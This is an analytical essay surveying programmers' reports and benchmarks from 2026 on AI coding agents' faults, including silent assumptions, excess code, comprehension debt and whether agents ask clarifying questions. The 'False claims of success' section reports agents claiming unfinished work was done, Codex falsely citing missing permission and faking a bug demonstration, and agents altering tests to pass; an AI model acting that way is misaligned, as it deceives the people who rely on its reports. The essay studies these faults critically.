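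This is a much stronger case for automated review than Cherny's pull-request count, because the team checked the reviewer against people before relying on it. But the reviewer improves mainly through failures that somebody notices, and an unnecessary layer of code or a deleted comment may never lead to an investigation the way a crash does. Once people stop reading the outer layers, they lose their best way to find out what the reviewer misses there.

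Wu's stated aim was for code review not to need people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January that AI might be doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. About six months later, people at Anthropic still reviewed the most important code by hand. Karpathy had complained that models don't ask for clarification, whereas Wu said Anthropic trained Claude to "make good assumptions" when a request was vague. This saves the user time when the assumptions are right, but it doesn't make wrong ones easier to notice.

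### The prediction about plan mode

Cherny expected planning to need less supervision as well. In the February interview, he said plan mode probably had "a limited lifespan" and suggested people might not need it in a month. A newsletter by Alastair (2026) dates the episode to 17 February, which would have put the end of plan mode in mid-March. Cherny still started about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. He said it did little more than add a sentence asking the model not to code yet, and that Claude Code had begun to enter it without being told.

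Plan mode remained in use despite the prediction. In August 2026, an Anthropic course page still taught engineers to revise and approve a plan before Claude changed any code. Approval of the individual steps that followed had become less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's tests, including one with 1,053 paid participants, found it at least as safe as manual approval. Those tests concerned harmful actions, and exporting the wrong fifty jobs is not an action that such a check should block.

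Some users dropped plan mode but kept making plans. The programmer hjaveed, in *3. Fable 5 Without the Token Anxiety*, replaced it with a document that he updated as the work went on, which is close to the detailed specification Karpathy preferred by April. Cherny may still be right that the separate mode will disappear, but the reason for it is that the user has to decide what the program should do, and better models had not yet changed that.

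### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested very light supervision on a large scale by having a swarm of agents build a web browser called FastRender. Lin, the engineer in charge, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

Cursor's first swarms had no leaders. Agents claimed tasks through a shared file, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then had planners study the code and create tasks, hundreds of workers carry them out, and a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. He had also tried an agent for quality control and resolving conflicts between changes, but removed it because it slowed the others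 down.

Programmers who examined the published code were unimpressed. Willison reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the project was failing its automatic checks and had no instructions for building the browser. One attempt to compile it ended with 34 errors. This is surprising, since an agent's loop normally corrects compiler errors. But with hundreds of workers changing the same code, one could easily break something another had just finished.

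Cursor's chief executive had described FastRender's rendering engine as written from scratch, with a custom system for running JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, found outside components for reading HTML, reading CSS and running JavaScript in the project's list, and concluded that FastRender was Servo, an older browser project, "with extra steps". The list does undercut the chief executive's description, but nindalf's conclusion goes too far, because a browser also has to work out where everything belongs on the page and draw it, and those three components don't do that.

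Cursor soon repaired the build and added instructions, and Willison got a working browser window. In an interview that Willison (2026) published on 23 January as *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin told him that Cursor had never intended the browser as production software. Goldman (2026) judged in Fortune that the browser was not ready for general use but thought the direction of progress was clear.

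Cherny could fairly object that this was not his method, since Cursor had removed its quality-control agent and he wanted a separate review of every change. The models were also those of January. But the task suited agents unusually well. Yan points out that the browser, like other famous swarm projects, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Lin was also more cautious with code that his company depended on. When agents spent three weeks converting part of Cursor's own editor to a different framework, the result passed the early automatic checks, but he wrote that it still needed "careful review".

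Another programmer, embedding-shapes, was so annoyed by the publicity for Cursor's FastRender that he built a browser himself by directing a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried the result and found it very impressive. It took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million by then for FastRender, and it displayed web pages without any outside Rust packages. FastRender was more ambitious, since it was also meant to run JavaScript, but that is unlikely to explain why it had eighty times as much code.

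## What other programmers reported in early 2026, and the view that the faults will last

In the week of Karpathy's notes, the software engineer Addy Osmani argued in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that some of the faults would remain even in the better models Cherny was counting on. His list of faults follows Karpathy's closely, so it adds little independent evidence. But he does explain how one small mistake grows into one that takes a lot of work to fix, and he worries about whether programmers will still understand the code they own.

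### How an early mistake spreads

Osmani describes what he calls "assumption propagation", in which the agent misunderstands something early and builds a whole feature on the misunderstanding. The programmer notices only several pull requests later, when the design is hard to change.

Suppose the repair shop's agent exports the price quoted for each job instead of the price the customer paid. The programmer then asks for a monthly income page, a tax summary and a page comparing the mechanics' earnings, and the agent reuses the export code for each. All four features are wrong, but they agree with one another. On the first day, the correction would have taken one line. Now it affects four features, and someone has to tell the accountant that the tax figures were wrong.

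Osmani thinks agents aim at "coherent output" and do not question the user's premises. In the repair shop, coherence hides the mistake, because a programmer who compares two of the pages sees the same totals. Starting a new session doesn't help much, because the agent doesn't remember guessing. It finds the quoted price used throughout the project and can reasonably take it for the shop's policy.

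He had seen code on his own teams that looked right in review but broke three commits (saved sets of changes) later, when someone altered a neighbouring system. He gives no details, so the cause may have been false assumptions or ordinary bugs.

According to Osmani, all this matters less in personal projects, prototypes and young companies with small teams. One person can know all the rules there and can throw code away without asking anyone. A large old system depends on unwritten rules, which an agent "can't intuit".

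A developer who commented on *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an August 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, had loved building a new project with Claude Code. The developer then used it on complicated software for reinsurance contracts and had to redo most of the work. The largest change worked for the case at hand but broke every other case. Two other commenters, who worked on new projects, said their agents' code was running without unusual trouble. The first developer's account is the most useful of the three because the same person used the same tool on both kinds of project. But an agent can make a new project large within days, and Osmani doesn't say when a project stops counting as new.

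### Comprehension debt

Osmani's larger worry was comprehension debt, the growing gap between the code a team owns and the code its members understand. Claude had recently written a feature that he had been putting off. The tests passed, and he skimmed the code and accepted it, but three days later he couldn't explain how it worked.

In March, *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) distinguished its subject from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. A team usually takes a shortcut knowingly and remembers roughly where it is, but comprehension debt builds up without anyone choosing it, while the code looks tidy and the tests pass. It becomes visible when someone has to change the code or explain a failure.

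Osmani credited the term "comprehension debt" to Jeremy Twei. Karpathy met it in a question, presumably from Twei, which lucapette reproduces in *Comprehension Debt*. The questioner asked whether Karpathy understood less and less of his own code because reviewing everything the AI wrote was so tedious. *Claude Code #4* records Karpathy's reply that he loved the term and hadn't come across it before. He found it "so very tempting to just move on" when a model's first attempt seemed to work. Twei did not coin the term, though. Duncan (2025) had quoted a definition by Jason Gorman of Codemanship on 4 November 2025, almost three months earlier, in which a team runs up comprehension debt by producing code faster than it can understand it.

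The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) used the related term "cognitive debt" in February and illustrated it with a student team from a course she had taught. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could not make a simple change without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had designed the system that way or how its parts fitted together. She attributed the problem to speed. Agents make work much faster, but a hurried team can lose track of its software even without them.

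Experienced programmers had the same trouble. In a second post, Storey named Simon Willison among those who described getting lost in their own projects and adding features with less confidence. Willison was looking for remedies that month and shared another programmer's trick of asking the model for two versions of each plan, a technical one for the model to use and an entertaining essay that gives the human an intuition for the design.

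Osmani's March essay also cites some experimental evidence, from a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI assistance and some without. Both groups took about the same time. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The trial shows that people can finish a task with AI and understand it less well than those who work without it. However, it tested individuals learning something new in a single task, and did not test whether a team's understanding of a system declines over months.

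Careful reading may not be enough to prevent this. Another of Newport's commenters, a manager who had recently gone back to programming, fixed a difficult bug with Claude Fable and spent several days reviewing the code before submitting it. It passed a strict review by colleagues. A week later the commenter "could barely explain it" to a superior, and decided to return to writing code by hand. Watching the agent like a hawk, as Karpathy advises, would have caught errors in that code, but the commenter had watched closely and still didn't know how the fix worked.

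After three or four commits, when a project starts to feel unfamiliar, the programmer who blogs as lucapette stops adding features and reads the code, leaving questions and instructions as comments. A new agent session then deals with the comments, and lucapette repeats both steps until there is nothing left to ask. By lucapette's estimate, they come to know the code as well as if they had written it. Nobody has measured that, but writing a question probably shows readers more about what they don't understand than approving a change does.

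### Whether the faults are inherent

Osmani wrote that the faults persist despite standing instructions and plan mode, and are "sometimes inherent to how these systems work". Later in the essay, he conceded that overcomplication, needless abstraction and dead code lessen as the models improve, but added that they would not disappear.

The concession greatly weakens the original claim, at least for those three faults. A fault that becomes rarer with each model may eventually be too rare to matter, even if it never reaches zero. For the faults to remain serious, something would have to stop the improvement, and Osmani doesn't say what.

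In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, published on 1 February, a researcher at New York University suggested that models may learn quick patching as their normal style because people write much of the world's software under deadlines and from unclear specifications. The researcher also doubted that the reasoning behind good design appears in the training data in a form a model can learn from, but suggested that better data or training signals might be enough to fix this. If so, the fault is not inherent, though it could still last for years.

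Silent assumptions need not be permanent, since a better model could notice that information is missing and ask for it. But no model can work out from an ambiguous request which price the shop's owner wants in the export if nothing in the project records it.

Comprehension debt is the problem in Osmani's argument that is hardest to solve with better models, because better models may increase it. Lucapette reported in about April that the debt grew faster as the models got faster. Programmers also have less reason to read code when it has fewer errors, and a team can have flawless code that none of its members understand.

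Cherny's side could reply that people won't need to understand the code if a model can explain and repair it. Lucapette rejected this, arguing that models still write poor code, but better models would remove that objection. Osmani made a more lasting objection in March when he pointed out that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of. His example was an item that turns completely transparent when the user drags it across the screen. A user would see that at once, but when the repair shop's income page is wrong, someone has to know what "income" was supposed to mean before they can ask a model to fix it.

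Cherny was still worried about code quality in September 2026. Willison quotes him as saying that without Anthropic's many automated checks, "you can end up with a mess" that is hard to maintain.

### Patches, duplicates and weak design

The New York researcher's post is the most detailed first-hand report from these months. It doesn't mention Karpathy, so it probably independently confirms several of the faults he described. The researcher had worked with agents for at least 15 hours a day, mainly Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and occasionally Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The project was a Python program that analysed code in a specialised language without running it.

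Part of the job was to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent first tried regular expressions (patterns for matching text). When it found these were not enough, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. The researcher called this "close the issue" mode, in which the agent looks for the smallest patch that passes the current tests and never reconsiders the design. Given one example of a task, the agent tended to write code that worked for that example and little else.

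It also wrote new code when the project already had code that did the same job, and the author warned that this can easily produce 2,000 lines of mostly duplicate code. When copying functions from one script into another, it sometimes silently left out those it assumed were unnecessary, which often caused bugs.

Karpathy complained that agents don't present tradeoffs, but the agent in this post often did. It would identify the root cause of a bug, say that fixing it would be a lot of work, and say it preferred the simplest fix. The researcher knew about the tradeoff but disagreed with the choice. Once the researcher outlined a better design, the agent built it efficiently, much as Karpathy's did when he suggested a way to replace 1,000 lines with 100.

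The researcher estimated that the project would have taken about a month without agents. With them, it took two weeks at 15 hours a day, or 210 hours, which is more than most people work in a month. The agents therefore roughly doubled the researcher's speed only if the month would have had equally long days; otherwise, the gain was much smaller.

*An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on the blog of the mathematician John D. Cook, is about a research project in which the code is the product. The post is undated but describes improvements from "last December-January" as recent. The author used Codex and estimated that agents helped with about 60% of the coding, up from 20% the previous August. The agents could write far more code than necessary, fail to fit it to the ideas behind the existing code, and focus on details when the problem was at a higher level. But in one case the author got the agent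 to cut a piece of its code to less than half its length without changing its behaviour. This is better evidence than Karpathy's exchange that agents can simplify their own work, because the post mentions no alternative design supplied by the author. However, the author mentions guiding the agent, which could include giving it a hint.

Lucapette had been using the agent OpenCode since January with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, usually on at least two projects at once. The models took shortcuts, duplicated code and left dead code behind. Automatic checks and written rules removed much of this but did almost nothing to improve the overall design. Lucapette called the agents "very reliable typists" and "terrible architects", saying they could write a function perfectly but put it in the wrong file.

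Some programmers saw no decline in quality. In bigwheels's thread, one commenter found the code better than before, because agents made improvements that the commenter had never thought of or couldn't be bothered to make. Willison said in the same thread that he would have been happy to write his agent's code himself. Programmers may disagree partly because they compare the code with different things. An agent's code can be better than what a busy programmer would have written but worse than what the same programmer would design with time to think.

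### Large gains and different ways of supervising

The machine learning researcher John Langford reported the largest gains. In his undated *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes*, he estimated that Claude multiplied what he could do in software engineering by 10 to 100. His main evidence was a new release of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine learning program he knew well. For the release, he worked through about 150 problems in his spare time, many of them old and difficult.

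He had managed teams for several years and had little time to code, and most of his field had moved to a programming language he used less fluently than C. Agents removed both obstacles. Because he had been coding very little, a large multiple of that amount may be less than it sounds, and someone who already programmed all day in a familiar language would have less to gain.

Langford disagreed with Karpathy about supervision. He considered the IDE a hindrance, and typically had about 13 agents open at once. He let them work on a separate machine where they could do little damage, and ignored what they did until they had finished, which he found more productive than watching them. He still checked their work, as Karpathy did, but later in the process. He told his readers "Don't trust the agents", put a lot of effort into tests, and read the code when it arrived as a pull request.

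Langford's agents needed the most help with the core parts of large systems. A feature for saving and resuming a job took him a month of intermittent work. He thought agents did better on problems that many programs had already solved, and Karpathy explained their failures with nanochat the same way.

Mitchell Hashimoto was more selective about what he gave an agent. He makes Ghostty, the terminal program Karpathy used for his Claude Code sessions. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026), published on 5 February, describes how he taught himself to use agents by doing all his work twice, first by hand and then by making an agent produce an equally good result without seeing his. This "excruciating" exercise got him to the point where agents were as fast as he was, but no faster.

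The gains came when he began giving an agent tasks it would almost certainly do well and working on something else in the meantime. He ran only one agent at a time, in the background, for perhaps 10% to 20% of the day. By then he was using a slow, careful mode of the agent Amp, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. His choice of tasks may explain why he reports so few of the faults Karpathy described.

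He also had more success with written instructions than Karpathy, whose instructions had not worked. Each line in Ghostty's AGENTS.md file responds to something an agent had done wrong, and Hashimoto wrote that the file "almost completely resolved them all". But his examples are agents that ran the wrong commands or found the wrong APIs, and those errors are easier to describe in a rule than a tendency to overcomplicate. The New York researcher's agent often didn't read the CLAUDE.md files, or forgot them soon afterwards.

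Armin Ronacher, who created the widely used web framework Flask, had worked with agents for longer than most. By June 2025 he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" (Ronacher 2025, *A Year Of Vibes*). In September he estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company. He warned at the time that agents make it easy to build systems that appear to behave correctly but have unclear behaviour when running (quoted in Willison 2025, *Armin Ronacher*).

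By 18 January 2026, eight days before Karpathy's notes, Ronacher was more worried about the users. In *Agent Psychosis*, he called agents "a huge productivity boost" but also "massive slop machines" for anyone who stops thinking. He had spent two months prompting Claude to excess and building tools he hardly used. Contributors sent him bad code and were puzzled when he refused it. He thought this happened because agents reinforced people's belief in their own ideas. He also pointed to Beads, a task tracker for agents that was itself written with agents and had reached 240,000 lines.

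As a maintainer of free software, he also received pull requests that took someone a minute to generate and would take him an hour to review. A commenter in bigwheels's thread described the same problem at a company, where colleagues gave a client's requirements to Claude or Cursor and shipped whatever passed the existing tests, without much understanding. When they had written the code themselves, they had tested it more and been more ready to support it.

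### False claims of success

The New York researcher encountered a fault that isn't on Karpathy's list, an agent reporting work it hadn't done. The researcher told the agent to remove every regular expression from the program. The agent left some in, said it had removed them all, and gave an arbitrary reason when asked why.

Luu had a more complicated case in 2025, with a model he thought was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. He asked Codex to find which change between two dates had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named a change made after the second date, which could not have been the right one. It then gave one or two other wrong answers, and finally a plausible one, which it reported having confirmed with a test.

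Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full working environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission for that, but offered one made with a browser testing tool. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something about it bothered Luu, so he tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had faked the demonstration by building an artificial page that would show the expected failure.

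Most programmers would have accepted the video, which is stronger evidence than they usually ask for. The case also shows a weakness in the advice to give agents success criteria. Codex met Luu's criterion, a video of the bug, without doing what the criterion was meant to check. Langford warned of a simpler version, in which agents change tests to make them pass. He had also seen agents fix a symptom instead of the underlying bug, or excuse a failure by saying the problem was already there.

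The model Luu used is now old, but he was still seeing invented explanations in mid-2026. In his experience, Claude Opus 4.8 produced them much more often than GPT-5.5, and the few people he asked agreed. But two benchmarks of how well models detect or avoid false information ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5. Luu suspected that the benchmarks measured something other than what happens during debugging, but he had not tested this.

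### The reports compared

The table compares what seven of these authors say about the main faults Karpathy listed. The last three rows cover faults missing from his list. A dash means the author does not mention the fault.

| Fault | Osmani | *Two Weeks* | *AI Odyssey* | Langford | Ronacher | Hashimoto | lucapette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumptions | Confirms | Confirms | – | – | – | – | – |
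| Failing to ask, object or present tradeoffs | Confirms | Partly disputes | – | – | Confirms | – | – |
| Excess code | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms | – | Confirms | – | Confirms |
| Unrequested edits | Confirms | – | – | Confirms, for tests | – | – | – |
| Faults continue despite written instructions | Confirms | Confirms | – | – | – | Disputes | Partly disputes |
| Patches and shortcuts in place of sound design | – | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms | – | – | Confirms |
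| Code fitted to the tests or examples | – | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms | – | – | – |
| False claims of success | – | Confirms | – | Warns of it | – | – | – |

Karpathy's complaint about excess code has the widest support from other programmers. His complaint about silent assumptions, which he called the most common fault, has much less, and Osmani's confirmation of it largely repeats Karpathy. This doesn't mean silent assumptions are rare, since a programmer learns of one only after it causes trouble, but can see that 2,000 lines are too many just by scrolling through them.

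### How many programmers had switched

Osmani used a poll by Ronacher to show how far the change had spread, but he reported the results in two ways that cannot both be right. Early in his essay, he says that 44% of 5,000 developers write less than a tenth of their code by hand and another 26% write between 10% and 50% of it by hand. Later, he says that 44% still write more than nine tenths by hand. The three groups would add up to 114% of the respondents.

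The early version is more likely to be correct. Its two ranges adjoin and leave a plausible 30% for people who write at least half their code by hand. The later figure looks like the same 44% with the scale reversed. Osmani does not reproduce the question or the full results, so only the original poll could settle which version is right. The difference matters because he relies on the later version when he says that a small group has raced ahead while the vast majority have hardly changed how they work. In the early version, 70% of respondents already wrote less than half their code by hand.

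Neither version is good evidence about programmers in general, because people who answer Ronacher's polls are probably keener on agents than most. A much larger survey supports this. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. About 47% of their code was written entirely by agents, and about 22% of the developers relied on agents for almost all of their code. That 22% is half the share in the early version of Ronacher's poll, even though the JetBrains survey took place several months later, when models were better. The two surveys asked different questions, however.

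Newport surveyed more than 300 developers in the winter of 2025–26 and wrote that the majority had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. He gives no percentages and doesn't say how he found the participants. At least one, the developer with the reinsurance software, was a reader who had written to him about loving Claude Code. The survey is consistent with Karpathy's guess that the shift extended well beyond him, but it can't show how common the shift was.

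### What self-selected reports can show

A single careful report is enough to show that a fault exists. The New York researcher's post, for example, showed that Opus 4.5 did not always report truthfully on its work. But none of these authors counted how many tasks went well, so the reports can't show how often a fault occurs. They also can't show whether Claude Code is worse than Codex, since the authors used the two tools on different projects.

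The results also vary a great deal by chance. Luu repeatedly gave the same models the same small programming tasks. On one task, making some code run faster, the typical variation between runs of GPT-5.5 was larger than the difference between the average results of the best and worst GPT models and settings he tried. A programmer who judges a new model better or worse after trying it twice may just have had lucky or unlucky runs.

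Programmers also gave conflicting but accurate accounts of their experience because their standards differed. Luu noticed that those who praised agents' tests had mostly done almost no testing before, while those who cared about testing found the same kind of tests poor.

Reports of time saved are even less reliable. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they used AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but developers probably still misjudge how much time AI saves them. Colin Cornaby, a developer quoted in Tsai's *LLMs and Software Development Roundup* (2026), compared the urge to try "just one more prompt" with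 gambling. Like gamblers, developers may remember the wins and forget the losses, and so overestimate the time they saved.

Controlled experiments also have a selection problem. METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that the results were unreliable and probably underestimated the speedup. Blog posts may overestimate it, since people who try an agent briefly and give up have less reason to write about it than people who have changed how they work.

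The date of a report matters too. In January, a senior engineer in Silicon Valley wrote to Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and cut a week's task to about two days. By August he had written again to say that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again, and that he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

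## Whether agents notice what they do not know and ask

Karpathy called wrong assumptions the agents' most common fault, but programmers' reports can't establish how common they are, because people usually don't notice an assumption until it causes trouble. Experiments can give a better estimate, since researchers deliberately remove information from a task and so know what the agent should ask about.

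To avoid the fault, an agent needs three separate abilities. In the repair shop example, it must first notice that it doesn't know which of the two stored prices the customer paid. It must then ask a question that gets the answer, such as "Should the file show the price quoted or the price paid?" A vague question like "Is there anything else I should know?" probably won't get it. Finally, it must write code that matches the reply.

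Asking can also delay the work. If a programmer gives an agent a long task and goes to lunch, and the agent stops after two minutes to ask about the colour of a button, the task sits idle until the programmer returns. Karpathy's advice to keep agents looping for longer only works if they seldom need an answer. Good programmers often avoid asking by looking things up, following the project's conventions, or making a choice that is easy to reverse and mentioning it afterwards. A fair test therefore has to count unnecessary questions as well as questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

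### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, the period of Karpathy's notes. Anthropic had Claude classify about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the agent Karpathy was using. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

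Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The 35% figure seems to conflict with Karpathy's complaint that agents don't present tradeoffs, but it doesn't measure how often the agent should have stopped but carried on. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which hints at missed stops, since the agent could presumably have asked for some of that information. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that plan mode may have affected the results.

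### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers knew what was missing. Half of its 300 tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are database queries in SQL. Human experts put three to five "blockers" into each task. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct solution: a missing value (42% of blockers), an ambiguous request (36%) or a contradiction (22%). One query had to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defined "quick".

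The agent could ask a simulated human questions. If a question was about a blocker, the reply gave the missing information; otherwise the reply was "irrelevant question". Reviewers rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess or that the agent could resolve from the project's files. Without the simulated human, the models used for checking could pass at most 5% of the tasks.

Most of these gaps can't be seen from the request alone. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Gaps in a short, self-contained problem are much easier to see. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed goals and technical requirements from small programming exercises, and the best of the eleven models they tested recovered about 95% of the missing requirements in conversation.

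Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of the blockers that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent asks two questions, one of which resolves a blocker. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.25, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. An ordinary average would be 0.375. The difference is larger for an agent that asks about everything. If it resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions, its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.08, so Ask-F1 is only about 0.15, while an ordinary average would be 0.44.

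When given all the missing information, the first four models tested passed 67% to 85% of the software tasks and 86% to 91% of the SQL tasks, counting a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeded. When they had to ask for the information, the best results were 9% on the software tasks and 39% on the SQL tasks. The table adds two newer models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Software tasks passed | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions | SQL tasks passed | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions |
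|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | 24 | 57 | 5 | 14 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 17 | 23 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 55 | 43 | 27 | 52 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 39 | 61 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 35 | 27 | 39 | 63 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 36 | 48 | 35 | 59 | 36 |

The pass rates understate how well the models ask questions, because an agent that resolves three of four blockers still fails the task. But even the best Ask-F1 in either field, GPT-5.5's on SQL, was only 0.59. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary work, where an agent can guess many of the missing details correctly or find them in the files.

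### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause and found that the pattern of causes differed between companies' models.

OpenAI's two early models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they lacked information. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per SQL task, although the tasks had four blockers on average. This closely matches Karpathy's description of a model that makes an assumption and acts on it.

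Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice that something was wrong. It was the only model that wrote that a task could not be done, but it then submitted an answer anyway. That fits another of Karpathy's complaints, that models "don't manage their confusion". The evidence for how often this happened is thin. The headline figure of 45% is nine cases out of 20, all from runs in which Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, the count was eight out of 20.

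Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but almost two thirds were irrelevant. Its questions were too broad, and it didn't learn to narrow them. A user would find this tiring, and a rule telling the agent to ask more questions would make the problem worse.

### Whether training can improve an agent's judgement

Osmani thought some of the agents' faults might be inherent. Trinh and colleagues tested whether failing to ask was one of them by training Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. The researchers trained it on 120 tasks in one field and tested it on 30 new ones. After training, it asked better questions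 and passed more tasks. Training on SQL also improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about SQL.

This is good evidence that the fault is not permanent, but every task in the training and the test had several blockers. A model that had learned only that something is always missing would also have improved, and it might pester users whose requests were complete. The penalty for irrelevant questions discourages that but doesn't rule it out, because no task tested whether the model would ask nothing when it had all the information it needed.

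GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers in the software tasks, up from 27% for GPT-5.4, and the pass rate rose from 1% to 32%. That supports Cherny's expectation that better models will remove the faults. But Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both resolved 35%, so a new model doesn't automatically ask better questions.

### Looking before asking

An agent can often find missing information without asking the user. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, which supports the case against constant questions.

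However, agents are not good at looking for information they lack. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project contained everything the agent needed to know, but the user did not know all of it. In their main example, payments keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The records show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The user hasn't realised this, so asking them wouldn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks on its first submission when given a full specification, but only 11% when given the user's partial instruction.

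Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts from all the models they tested. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. These agents had the information in their context windows but didn't act on it.

Planning first did not help much. Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan and then carry it out, and none completed more tasks than it had without a plan. The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the job. Because the agents carried out their own plans, the experiment shows little about Karpathy's use of plan mode, in which a person reads and corrects the plan. But that person may have to spot what the plan leaves out.

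Reminding agents to think about the request also made little difference. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which agents were told to check their interpretation of a bug report before editing any code. Claude resolved 65.2% of the reports without the reminder and 64.8% with it, while GPT-5 went from 44.4% to 46.0%.

### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) consider a question useful only if it concerns something that affects the result and the user can answer it. Someone reporting a bug can usually copy the error message but can't describe the internal state of a cache. In their tests, error messages and similar details of the failure seemed to matter most to an agent's success, though the differences between types of information were not statistically clear.

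They trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions that met both conditions. A coding agent given the answers to its questions fixed as many bugs from incomplete reports as one given the answers to GPT-5's questions, although the small model asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results, and sometimes made them worse by filling the context with irrelevant material. GPT-5 also played the user in these tests and had the complete bug report, so real users would probably answer less reliably. Still, the result weakens the objection that an agent must ask more questions to make fewer wrong assumptions.

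Requiring an agent to ask questions doesn't ensure that it asks good ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied agents that use web browsers for tasks such as ordering food or sending email. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question, it still did not recover the performance it had lost to users' incomplete requests. These were not programming tasks, but coding agents use the same kind of model.

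### SWE-Clar and what agents do with the answers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best measurement of recent models. Its 100 tasks are based on real software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files. It can question a simulated client without a time limit, and then has to build the software without further contact.

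Two separate runs start from the end of that conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, and its implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, 512 in all, with half marks for partly correct answers. The resulting clarification score measures what the agent understood, whether it learned this from the client or worked it out from the files.

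| Model | Clarification score (%) | Implementation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 57 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2 | 39 |

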